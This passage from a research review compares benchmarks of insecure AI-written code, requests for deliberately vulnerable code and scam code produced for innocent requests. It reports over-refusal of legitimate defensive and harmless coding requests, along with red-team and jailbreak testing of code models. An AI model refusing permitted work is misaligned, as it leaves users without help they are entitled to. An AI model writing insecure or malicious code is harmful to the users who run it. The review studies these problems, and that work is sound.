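| DualGauge, Codex agent with GPT-5.4 | Python | Plain description | 46.7% | 24.3% | 48% |
| LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 | Seven languages | Part of a real project | about 90% | 25.1% | about 72% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | Seven languages | Part of a real project | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| LSCBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Seven languages | Part of a real project | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |

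CWEval and LSCBench grade code by attacking the running program, and DualGauge uses both attacks and an LLM judge. DualGauge has 307 tasks and credits a program only if it passes every test for its task. GPT-5's working code was insecure about as often in C++ and JavaScript as in Python (58% and 60%), although much less of its code worked in those two languages.

The measured rate of insecure code depends more on the choice of tasks than on the choice of model. On CWEval, 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers worked but were insecure, the lowest figure among the newest flagship models. On LSCBench, the same model's figure was 64%. LSCBench is meant to be hard. Its 450 tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities. Among the public vulnerabilities, its builders favored those with large fixes in large projects. Each vulnerability is used for three tasks, in which the agent fills in the affected functions,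 rewrites whole files or rebuilds a larger part of the project. Even Claude Fable 5 produced working, secure code in all three tasks for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

In one such failure, Kimi-K3 had to rewrite a Java file that imports archives. The specification required the program to read each entry as YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi-K3 wrote the file, compiled the project and built 33 checks of its own, one of which helped it find and fix a bug. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used a YAML reader that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary program objects. On the same task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's restricted reader and passed both sets of tests.

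The six agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. They almost never succeeded when the defence was to withhold certain data from a response (0.7%) or to refuse to contact certain network addresses (2.4%). Wu and colleagues explain that a length check is part of writing a function well, while the other defences depend on a policy that the specification never states. It's debatable how far this is the model's fault, since a human developer with the same specification might have to ask which data was private.

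Rankings of programming languages also depend on the mix of weaknesses tested. C ranked best on LSCBench, where nearly all the C tasks concern memory safety. On CWEval, which reports its memory tasks separately, C was the worst language for 27 of 32 models. Libraries also affect how often code is insecure. When the task was to check a digital signature, 73% of working Go programs were insecure but only 4% of working Python programs were, because the usual Python library doesn't decode a signed token until the programmer names the algorithm.

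Researchers still use static analysers to check code from recent models. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs from 26 short descriptions, then scanned the results with two analysers, CodeQL and Bandit. The scanners found at least one problem in 46% of first drafts from Opus 4.8, 53% from Sonnet 4.6, 65% from Sonnet 5 and 69% from Haiku 4.5. Surikov did not test whether the programs worked.

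None of these benchmarks covers the files that configure cloud servers and containers, so the available figure comes from a report by the security company IOActive, *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026). Such files earned 40.5% of the possible points for security, compared with 60.8% for typical AI-written code. These numbers are rough, since the report gives its overall average as 58.9% in one place and 58.1% in another.

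### Code from real conversations

Benchmarks concentrate on risky tasks, so they can't show how often ordinary users receive insecure code. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, looked at 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations that contained code, from April 2023 to May 2024. They scanned the code with OpenGrep, a static analyser, using 648 security rules in six languages. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rates are old, but the requests are real:

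| Type of code | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Uses hash functions | about 20% |
| C and C++ programs, for unsafe memory functions | 15% |
| Java code that rebuilds objects from stored data | 11% |
| Contains database commands, for SQL injection | 4% to 6% |
| Generates random numbers | about 0.5% |

The figure for SQL injection is a range because the study's stated percentage doesn't match its stated number of conversations. The figure for random numbers is the most trustworthy, because the researchers read the flagged samples and kept only those in which the weakness mattered for security. The figure for C and C++ is harder to interpret. Most of the flagged programs used `scanf`, a standard function for reading input, and the rule flags any use of it. Many of these programs could be exercises that no attacker will reach. On the other hand, Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that the scan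 misses memory errors that don't involve one of the listed functions.

All of these rates are well below those on LSCBench or DualGauge. The models tested here were weaker, so the difference must come from the tasks and the checker. Real requests include many simple programs, and the rules check for a short list of known mistakes instead of attacking the code. A company would learn little from either kind of rate about how much insecure code its developers receive without looking at what those developers ask for.

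### Are newer models improving?

Newer models are getting better at writing secure code, but unevenly. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 32 models from seven families, with 100 attempts at each task. In every family, the newest flagship model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest one did, but every family still produced some code that worked but was insecure.

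Their main measure is the percentage of all answers that work but are insecure. For OpenAI, it fell from 31% with GPT-4o to about 10% with GPT-5, then rose to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google, it fell only slightly, from 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But far more of Google's code now works, and the insecure share of that working code fell from 45% to 30%, which is progress for anyone who uses it.

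New versions can also bring back old weaknesses or add new ones. In one task, the program searches a text for a pattern that the user supplies. Older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search. The newest ones treat the pattern as a regular expression, which is written in a small search language, and an attacker can write one that keeps the program busy almost indefinitely. Surikov's scans also produced more findings per program for Sonnet 5 than for the older Sonnet 4.6.

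Models have barely improved on some weaknesses. Nearly every model still writes code that copies user input into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

### Does asking for secure code help?

In 2024, asking models to write secure code helped a little. Peng and colleagues added a sentence asking for secure code without vulnerabilities to the CWEval prompts. The share of first attempts that both worked and were secure rose by about 4 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku and by less than 1 point for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It fell by almost 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B because fewer of its programs worked.

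A similar one-sentence reminder helps most current agents much more. On LSCBench, it raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 and 17 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1. The share of programs that worked changed little. Even with the reminder, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were insecure.

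Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that models lack knowledge of secure coding. That may be true of the weaknesses that the reminder hardly affected, such as revealing private data. But a model that nearly doubles its score after a one-sentence general reminder could already write much of the secure code and didn't do so unasked. Patir and colleagues reach a similar view from a small sample of failed programs. In nine of ten failures to control input, the program already had some defence, such as a list of forbidden characters, that didn't cover the attack.

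Specific feedback also helps. When Datta and colleagues showed five models the detector's findings and asked for a revision, the average share of secure answers rose from 71% to 77%, and two more rounds raised it to 79%. But the same detector graded the revisions, so some of the gain may come from code that avoids the patterns it flags without being safer.

Surikov's experiment partly avoids this problem. In one version, a separate language model reviewed the code, and the model that had written it made repairs using only that review and general guidance on the weaknesses. CodeQL and Bandit then found 42% fewer problems on average. The reduction was 57% when the model also received the scanners' own findings, but that figure is less convincing because the same scanners graded the repaired code. In both versions, some repairs introduced a type of problem that the first draft didn't have, at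 a rate between 15% and 22% depending on the model and the version.

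## Which requests fall between the two properties?

Malicious-request compliance and insecure code generation each combine one kind of request with one kind of output. Two other combinations are possible, and neither definition covers them:

| | The model writes a vulnerable program | The model writes a malicious program |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Insecure code generation: the login page open to SQL injection | A trading script that hands the user's money to a thief |
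| Harmful request | A flaw for the user to hide in someone else's software | Malicious-request compliance: the keystroke recorder |

The bottom-left cell is not clear-cut, because a saboteur who wants to plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a program) may send a model the same words as a lecturer who wants a class exercise. The lecturer's intent is benign, which puts the request in the top row with the web shop owner's. But the shop owner never wanted a flaw, so it is easier to group all requests for deliberately vulnerable code, whatever their purpose.

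### Asking for vulnerable code on purpose

Teachers are among those with a good reason to ask a model for insecure code. Frazier and Damevski (2026), in *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, used GPT-4o-mini to insert chosen CWE types into students' own final projects in two university courses. The model produced six flawed files per project, and the instructor picked one to show the student. Other students saw a textbook example of the same weakness. In their comments, students described flaws in their own code as clearer and more relevant, but the two groups' survey scores hardly differed. The benefit is therefore unproven, though the purpose is plainly harmless. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) describes a classroom tool whose model deliberately suggests insecure code so that the instructor can see whether students accept it.

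Developers of vulnerability detectors also need flawed code for training and testing. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) collected 1,000 real source files in each of four programming languages, then had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, add between one and nine weaknesses to a file while keeping the program working.

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) explains why detector developers might prefer having a model add known flaws to safe programs over collecting flawed code from real projects. Earlier research found that 20% to 71% of the labels in such collections were wrong. When the model adds a known flaw, someone only has to confirm that it is there.

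The obstacle is that models may refuse. Carleo and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a code-specialised model, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They took 70 safe Python programs from two public collections, PromSec and SafeCoder. Each prompt contained a description of the program, the program itself and an instruction to rewrite it with an SQL injection flaw. It gave no reason for wanting the flaw. Each model answered every prompt three times:

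| Model | PromSec: refused | PromSec: flaw added | SafeCoder: refused | SafeCoder: flaw added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0% | 32% | 7% | 50% |
| 7B | 73% | 22% | 5% | 94% |
| 14B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 7B model's results are the strangest, because it refused more often on the PromSec programs than on the SafeCoder programs, even though the instruction was the same. The PromSec programs are longer web applications with several pages, while the SafeCoder programs are mostly short snippets. Carleo and colleagues suggest that the longer programs look more like the harmful examples that the model learned to refuse. This is a guess based on 20 PromSec programs, and the collections also differ in the database libraries they use. Still, a tester who had tried only the short snippets would have concluded that the 7B model hardly ever refuses such requests.

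The 3B model almost never refused, but it often failed to add the flaw. Sometimes it copied the safe program and added a comment, and sometimes it changed the wrong part. A model that is willing to write a flaw may therefore be unable to do it. Counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance would give the 3B model a score of 100% on PromSec, although it did what the user asked only about a third of the time.

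### Should a model agree?

The rules in *PurpCode* forbid the model from showing vulnerable code, even for education or demonstration, though it may describe a weakness in words. In one example, a user asks for a Python program that sends an email and adds, "Ensure security measures are not considered." The model declines to write code that leaves security out on purpose. The training method also favours refusing over writing vulnerable code, since a refusal earns 80% of the reward for secure code and vulnerable code earns nothing.

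There are decent arguments for such a rule. A model can't check who is asking, and a saboteur can claim to be a lecturer. Teaching examples can also end up in real software when someone copies them without the warning. A developer who tells a model to ignore security may also be wrong about the risk. In another of PurpCode's example requests, a user asks for a program that runs shell commands when it receives a notification, and says it needs no input checks because the data comes from trusted internal devices. That may be true at first but stop being true when someone later connects the program to something else.

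The rule also has a more practical origin in how the model is graded. PurpCode instructs the model not to include unsafe code anywhere in its answers, even in parts that never run, because static analysers will check all of it. An analyser can't distinguish a classroom example from a mistake. Refusing the lecturer is therefore sensible for a model graded this way, but it doesn't show that the lecturer's request is dangerous.

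Some people need vulnerable code to build defences. PurpCode, for example, used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to write programs that broke particular security rules, so that its training data would cover rare weaknesses. An analyser confirmed flaws in 2,485 of these programs. A model that followed PurpCode's rules would have refused to write them.

Refusing may also achieve little. Someone who asks for SQL injection by name already knows what it is, and any introduction to the subject shows how to write it. Carleo and colleagues make this point about their own work, although they still rate the risk of misuse as moderate. The argument is weaker when the user wants the flaw hidden from reviewers, since hiding it takes more skill.

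One compromise would be to help users who explain their purpose, but older models seem to have refused such users more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The refusal rate, which includes vague answers that avoided useful detail, was 12.2% across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. It was 34.3% for requests to analyse malware and 43.8% for requests to harden a system against attack. When users said that they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, the rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they didn't.

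Users may have mentioned authorisation more often when their requests sounded dangerous. To check this, Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to omit the mention of authorisation, and the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because a second attempt at a refused prompt sometimes succeeds anyway. The models also date from 2024, and few of the requests were for vulnerable code. Still, the study shows that a refusal policy can greatly hinder defenders, and that stating a purpose helps only if developers have trained the model to consider it.

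The case for helping seems stronger when a request involves a textbook flaw in a program that the user supplies, because the user gets something useful and an attacker gets very little. Refusal is clearly right when the request is to hide a flaw in other people's software. The email program lies in between, and the best response is probably to write a secure version and tell the user so. PurpCode's rules allow this, since they let a model decline the unsafe part of a request and do the rest.

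XSCode, PurpCode's main test of false refusals in code generation, can't measure how the ban affects people with legitimate reasons to request insecure code. It contains 589 harmless coding requests, and its builders removed any that expressed a preference about security, so it excludes a lecturer's request for a flawed example.

### Innocent requests that produce malicious code

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens on the trading site pump.fun. ChatGPT's script sent the user's private wallet key, which gives full control of the money in the wallet, to a web address run by thieves. After several rounds of fixing errors with ChatGPT's help, the user ran the script and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

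*Scam2Prompt*, which opens with this case, traces the mistake to the model's training data. The trading site offered no official way for programs to buy tokens. The thieves had published documentation for a service that claimed to do this, and had spread it across sites that programmers trust, such as GitHub and Stack Exchange. The documentation's wording closely matched the user's request. Unlike in the case of the insecure login page, someone intended the harm, but the thieves were not part of the conversation.

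To find out how common this is, the Scam2Prompt team built an automatic test:

1. Start from two public lists of scam sites and keep the 28,570 pages that still load.
2. Have a language model read each page and write coding requests that the page would seem to answer.
3. Give the requests to the models under test.
4. Extract every web address from the resulting code and check it with three scam detectors. One alarm is enough to count the program as malicious.

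Across about 265,000 requests and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3), 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The requests were written to lead towards scam pages, so this is not the rate ordinary programmers would see.

The team then built a harder test, Innoc2Scam-bench, from the 3,150 requests (about 1.2% of the total) for which all four models had produced malicious code. Of these, 1,991 named a known scam site, and it is debatable whether a model is at fault for using an address that the user supplied. The team therefore kept only a random 400 of them, along with all 1,159 requests that named no scam site. Three reviewers removed anything that wasn't a normal request for code, which left 1,377 prompts, including 1,035 that named no scam site. About half have nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

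Seven newer models took this test. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Refused | Malicious, share of all prompts | Malicious, share of completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 34.3% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.9% | 47.3% | 47.9% |

The rates are high because the test contains only prompts on which four models had already failed, and the team describes the rates as stress-test results. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. Leaving out the prompts that name a scam site barely changes the range, which becomes 13.8% to 48.8% of prompts.

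Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's large safety lead over GPT-5 in the third column comes from refusals. On the 637 prompts that all seven models completed, Gemini's code was malicious 22.3% of the time and GPT-5's 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's refusals kept some users away from thieves, but it also refused 380 of the 1,035 prompts that named no scam site. Those users had asked for nothing wrong and needed either a script that used a legitimate service or an explanation that none existed.

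Safeguards designed for malicious requests hardly help here, because the request contains nothing objectionable. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which screens both prompts and answers, blocked none of the prompts and caught at most 0.7% of any model's malicious code. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious answers, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check every address worked better, lowering its malicious rate from 50% to 29%. The team recommends looking up each address in a scam database before the user sees the code. The test grades answers with the same kind of check, so this lookup would catch nearly everything the test counts as malicious, but it would miss scams too new to be in any database.

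### Where to count each cell

Requests for deliberately vulnerable code belong with malicious-request compliance and the false refusal rate, because the issue is whether the model should do what the user asks. A vulnerability rate doesn't measure this, since the user asked for the flaw. Supplying the flaw counts as compliance with a malicious request if the user says it is for someone else's software, and refusing counts as a false refusal if the user gives a believable harmless purpose. Results for prompts that give no purpose, like those of Carleo and colleagues, need to be reported separately.

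A few requests for flawed code can noticeably change a model's vulnerability rate if the tester leaves them in, even though the security of its ordinary code stays the same. Suppose 20 of a test's 200 coding requests ask for a flaw, and a model writes insecure code for 54 of the other 180, or 30%. If it also supplies all 20 requested flaws, the rate for the whole test is 74 out of 200, or 37%. If it refuses those 20 and the tester counts refusals as secure, the rate is 54 out of 200, or 27%.

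Malicious code written for an innocent request belongs with insecure code generation. The user did nothing wrong, and the model should complete the same task without the harmful code. This case still needs a separate measurement, because a static analyser that looks for CWE weaknesses doesn't identify malicious web addresses.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) includes all 1,377 Innoc2Scam-bench prompts in the larger of its two prompt banks, a set of 6,675 meant to measure compliance with malicious-code requests. The paper accurately describes these prompts as developer requests that never state malicious intent, and includes them as an indirect way of drawing out harmful code. If a model refused every other prompt in the bank but answered these 1,377 with working scripts that use only legitimate services, a tester who counted every working answer as compliance would report a rate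 of 21%, even though the model had helped no attacker.

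## Do models that refuse malicious requests also write more secure code?

The evidence so far shows no reliable link. Models that are better at refusing malicious requests write more secure code on some pairs of refusal and security benchmarks and less secure code on others. Coding ability also complicates the comparison because it affects both scores.

### The pattern of 2023

In CyberSecEval's first results, models that complied more often with malicious requests also seemed to write less secure code. Bhatt and colleagues found that models with higher code quality scores tended to pass the insecure-code test less often. The models also did worse on security in the programming languages they wrote best. CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which they describe as the most capable coding model they tested, passed the insecure-code test 75% of the time. In the cyberattack test, the code-specialised Code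 Llama models complied more often than the general Llama 2 models.

Bhatt and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each finding, and present both as guesses. A model that is better at learning patterns in its training data will also learn the insecure habits there. Code Llama models may comply more because they can do what the attacker asks, and possibly because they had less safety training. Neither explanation implies that a model's willingness to help attackers makes its ordinary code less secure, or the reverse.

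The first finding is also weaker than it looks. Code gets a higher quality score when it is more similar to the original, insecure code, so some of the score's correlation with failing the security test comes from how the score is calculated.

### How ability can connect two unrelated failures

Suppose two models each refuse 30% of attack requests, and 40% of the working programs each one writes contain a security weakness. They differ only in ability. The weaker model produces something usable in 40% of its attempts, and the stronger one does so in 90%.

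| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack requests that get real help | 28% | 63% |
| Ordinary requests that get insecure code, if broken code passes the test | 16% | 36% |
| Ordinary requests that don't get secure code, if broken code fails the test | 76% | 46% |
| Insecure share of working code | 40% | 40% |

The stronger model looks worse in the first two rows because its answers work more often. If a tester plotted many such models on these two measures, the points would lie on a straight line, and the tester might conclude that one failure causes the other.

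The third row reverses the result for insecure code. The stronger model now looks more secure because this scoring method counts the weaker model's broken programs against it. A study of the same models could therefore find that the two failures rise together or that one rises as the other falls, depending on how it handles code that doesn't run.

Statisticians can remove the effect of a third quantity with a partial correlation. A correlation, written $r$, runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. If $c$ is compliance, $v$ is the rate of insecure code and $a$ is ability, then

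$$r_{cv \cdot a} = \frac{r_{cv} - r_{ca}\,r_{va}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ca}^2)(1 - r_{va}^2)}}$$

If each failure has a correlation of 0.7 with ability, ability alone would produce a correlation of $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ between the two failures. An observed correlation of 0.49 would then fall to zero after controlling for ability.

The scoring method appears to matter in practice. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested four models on Python tasks in *SECCODEPLT* and found that the larger ones generally wrote more secure code, the opposite of CyberSecEval's pattern. Their benchmark runs many of the programs against test cases and counts a crash as a failure, whereas CyberSecEval passes any answer in which its detector finds no known weakness. GPT-4o did best, with 52% to 57% of its programs secure, depending on the type of task and check. CodeLlama-34B did worse than the general model Llama-3.1-70B,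 and Yang and colleagues suspect this is because it is smaller.

Yang and colleagues also blame CyberSecEval's prompts. An LLM judge rated only 68% of the Python prompts as relevant to security, and judged that only 42% described the original code well enough for a model to reproduce what it did. On the prompts about predictable random numbers, GPT-4o scored almost 100% for security with code that generated no random numbers. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival benchmark, but they say they tuned the judge's instructions to favour CyberSecEval.

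Specialising in code now seems to make little difference to how secure a model's code is. Veracode, which sells software security tools, reported in *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026) that coding-specialised models passed 51% of its security tests on average and general-purpose models 52%. Both figures are below the report's overall average of 56%, so the comparison must leave out some of the stronger models. Still, a one-point gap is far too small to support a general rule that code-specialised models write less secure code.

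### Compliance fell while insecure code stayed

If the two failures had a common cause, a large change in one would probably come with a change in the other. Between 2023 and 2024 this doesn't seem to have happened. As described earlier, average compliance in CyberSecEval's cyberattack test fell from 52% to 28%. Bhatt and colleagues didn't report new results for insecure code in spring 2024, but Wan and colleagues ran those tests a few months later:

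| Rate of insecure code | Completing existing code | Following an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 30.55% | 38.57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.84% | 35.24% |

The seven models from 2023 averaged 30% over both kinds of prompt. These two newer and much more capable models would have done no better than that even if every prompt had been of the easier kind. Wan and colleagues again found that models with more parameters wrote more insecure code, and that Llama 3 8B wrote less of it than the 405B model. The Llama 3 models refused attack requests about as often as comparable models from other companies.

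The comparison is rough because the models changed between the tests. A proper comparison would use the same models, or at least the same families, on both tests at both dates. Even so, refusal training seems unlikely to have improved secure coding much, since models this strong still failed about a third of the tests.

The gap has persisted in newer models. Veracode says its 56% average has barely changed since its first tests, although models have become far better at writing syntactically correct code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study in which four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, produced working code far more often than secure code across 200 tasks. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, paid for the study but says it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions.

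Some current models have very different results on the two properties. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every risky request in the tests by Saebo and colleagues described earlier, but 72% of its working programs on LSCBench were insecure. The two tests use different tasks, and nearly all of the closed products' refusals came from filters outside the models, so the refusals are even less likely to be connected to how securely the models themselves write code.

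### Five models tested on both properties

*PurpCode* makes a more direct comparison possible. To judge their own model, its researchers ran five others through three tests of secure code and two tests of attack requests, all with the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). Higher is safer in every column, and each figure is a percentage:

| | Secure code: CyberSecEval | Secure code: CodeLMSec | Secure code: red team | Safe answers: CyberSecEval | Safe answers: red team |
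|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1 | 78.1 | 50.1 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.3 | 77.1 | 48.1 | 98.1 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.5 | 57.8 | 44.2 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| o4-mini | 64.5 | 67.6 | 53.6 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 99.7 | 91.8 |

The two red-team columns come from a competition in which university teams tried to make code models misbehave in conversations of up to five turns. "Safe answers" are those that an LLM judge decided gave an attacker no real help, so they include useless answers as well as refusals.

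*PurpCode* notes that, surprisingly, the Qwen3 models beat o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on the two public tests of secure code, even though the Qwen3 series has no documented safety training and the developers of the other two models emphasise it. The shared system prompt, which contained general safety rules, may have helped the Qwen3 models.

The paper gives no correlations between the columns. The ones below are a new calculation from its published scores. Take the two CyberSecEval columns first. The average is 68.06 for secure code ($x$) and 98.5 for safe answers ($y$). For each model, subtract the average from each score and multiply the two differences. For o4-mini, for example, this gives $-3.56 \times 1.1 = -3.92$, a negative number because the model is below average on one property and above average on the other. Adding up the five products and dividing by the spread of the scores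 gives the correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y - \bar{y})^2}} = \frac{-4.86}{\sqrt{30.99 \times 5.74}} \approx -0.36$$

On these two tests, then, the models that handled attack requests more safely wrote slightly less secure code. The other pairs of tests give quite different answers:

| | Safe answers: CyberSecEval | Safe answers: red team |
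|---|---|---|
| Secure code: CyberSecEval | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Secure code: CodeLMSec | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Secure code: red team | +0.97 | −0.50 |

Someone could cite the +0.97 to argue that refusing malicious requests and writing secure code go together, or the −0.50 to argue that they conflict, even though both figures use the same five models and the same measurements of secure code.

### Why five models cannot settle the question

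With so few models, a single one can decide the result. Leaving out o4-mini changes the correlation from −0.36 to almost exactly zero. Adding PurpCode-32B changes it to +0.08, and changes the −0.50 in the bottom row to +0.50. PurpCode-32B is reasonable to exclude because its developers trained it on both properties at once, but one model shouldn't be able to reverse the conclusion. The usual 95% confidence interval around −0.36 runs from about −0.94 to +0.76, which rules out very little. Two of the five models also belong to the same family, so the effective sample is smaller than five.

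The scores for CyberSecEval's attack requests are also close to the maximum. The best and worst of the five models are 2.9 percentage points apart, or about 29 answers out of 1,000. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B differ by two answers. *PurpCode* describes the test as saturated and calls for harder ones. It also replaced the original judge, which it considered too strict for flagging general explanations that wouldn't help an attacker much. The new judge may be fairer, but it probably raised the scores.

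Giving all five models the same system prompt makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it also means the scores reflect performance with a safety reminder. On LSCBench, a reminder nearly doubled one model's share of working, secure programs and hardly affected another's. The five models might therefore rank differently without the prompt, which is how many developers would use them.

The university teams wrote the red-team conversations to defeat an 8-billion-parameter version of PurpCode, so the conversations target that model's weak points and may miss those of Claude or o4-mini. Because the teams also earned credit for getting the model to write insecure code, many of their requests were probably attempts to provoke a weakness rather than ordinary requests.

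The remaining figure, +0.97, is harder to dismiss. The five models rank in the same order on both tests, from DeepSeek-R1 at the bottom to Claude Sonnet 4 at the top. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so a given pair of unrelated tests has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking them the same way. With six pairs of tests, the chance of at least one match is up to 5%, which is low but doesn't rule out luck.

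One possible explanation is that a model inclined to refuse attacks also refuses suspicious coding requests, and an answer without code contains nothing for the analyser to flag. But Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't fit this explanation well, because in the red-team conversations it wrote the most secure code of the five models and also gave the most help to attackers.

Tests of the same property don't agree with each other either. The two measures of safe answers have a correlation of −0.27, so a model's score on one poorly predicts its score on the other. Among the three measures of secure code, the pairwise correlations are +0.49, +0.06 and −0.34. With this much disagreement within each property, the correlations between the two properties are weak evidence of how they are related.

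### What larger comparisons add

SecCodePLT also covers both properties, but it tests only GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on both. To test compliance with malicious requests, Yang and colleagues built a small network with a web server and a database, then asked each model to carry out the steps of an attack on it, from finding a way in to stealing the data. GPT-4o wrote the most secure code of the four models in the secure coding test, but it refused only 8% and 10% of the time on the two most dangerous attack steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 94% and 90% of the time on those steps.

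This shows that a model can be a relatively secure coder and still refuse very little. It doesn't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused far more, wrote more secure code or less, because Yang and colleagues didn't include it in that part. The published sample of the attack instructions begins by presenting the user as a security researcher conducting a test, so GPT-4o's willingness to help may not count as a failure under a definition based on openly stated malice.

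A test that counts successful attacks also mixes a model's willingness to attack with its ability to do so. In a later version of the experiment, Llama-3.1-70B completed an average of only 0.1 of the five attack steps, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the three completed a whole attack in 500 attempts.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 models, the largest set tested on both properties. Its code security score combines tests from CyberSecEval 3 and SecCodePLT. Its "safety alignment" score measures how well a model handles harmful content, and its "jailbreak robustness" score measures how well a model resists prompts designed to get around its refusals. Neither of these two scores is limited to cyberattacks, so they measure compliance with malicious requests only indirectly.

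Across all the models in the study, code security has a correlation of 0.73 with a score for avoiding false statements. Knowing a country's capital doesn't help anyone write a safe database command, but Deniz and colleagues attribute such correlations to improvements in models' core capabilities, which can raise both scores. Those improvements could also explain a strong correlation between refusal and secure code in a sample like this one.

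Deniz and colleagues list the scores of the 20 models with the highest overall results. Six of them show how differently the properties can combine:

| | Safety alignment | Jailbreak robustness | Code security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4 | 99.0 | 56.8 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.4 | 51.8 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.6 | 90.2 | 79.7 |
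| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.5 | 75.0 |

Microsoft's Phi-4 has the second-highest safety alignment score of the 20 models but the lowest code security score. DeepSeek-R1 is vulnerable to many jailbreaks but writes more secure code than Claude 4.5, which resists nearly all of them.

Across all 20 models, the correlation between code security and safety alignment is +0.13, and between code security and jailbreak robustness it is +0.34, calculated from the published scores. With only 20 models, neither correlation is statistically significant. Five of the models are different sizes of Qwen3.5 and have nearly identical scores on harmful requests. Without those five, the correlation with jailbreak robustness rises to +0.50, just short of the usual threshold for significance, so code security and jailbreak robustness may be moderately linked.

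The choice of models also distorts these figures. A model reaches the top 20 on its average of nine scores, including the ones being compared, so a model with a poor score on one usually needs a good score on another. Selecting models this way tends to lower the correlations among the scores. For example, the correlation between code security and avoiding false statements falls from 0.73 across all the models to 0.14 in the top 20. The low correlation between code security and safety alignment might also be higher across all the models, although ability would account for some of the increase.

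### What a better study would hold fixed

A good test of the link would need many more unrelated models than *PurpCode* compared. For a true correlation of size $r$, the approximate number that gives an 80% chance of detecting it is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This comes to about 29 models for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Several sizes of the same model shouldn't count as separate evidence, since one developer trained them in much the same way. Deniz and colleagues tested enough models to detect a moderate link, but they would need malicious requests that concern cyberattacks and a way to account for ability.

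The conditions of the test matter as much as the number of models. A study would need to keep at least these the same for every model:

- **The version and setting.** Both tests should use the same release of a model with the same system prompt, and include a run without safety reminders. For closed products, the results should distinguish the model's own refusals from those of outside filters.
- **The treatment of ability.** The measure of insecure code should be the insecure share of working programs, with refusals reported separately. For attack requests, researchers should record whether the model agreed to help as well as whether its help would work. They could then compare models of similar coding ability or use a partial correlation.
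- **The requests.** The coding tasks should be ordinary ones, with no attempt to provoke a weakness, and the attack requests should be openly malicious. The attack requests also need to be hard enough that the models' scores differ by more than a few answers.
- **The graders.** Every model should face the same checks for each property. Using at least two tests per property would show whether a model's score depends mostly on the model or on the test.

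Comparing models from different companies can't show whether training for one property affects the other. A company that invests heavily in refusal training may also invest in secure coding, so its models could do well on both even if neither kind of training affects the other property. To test for an effect, researchers have to start from one model, train it on a single property, and measure both before and after.

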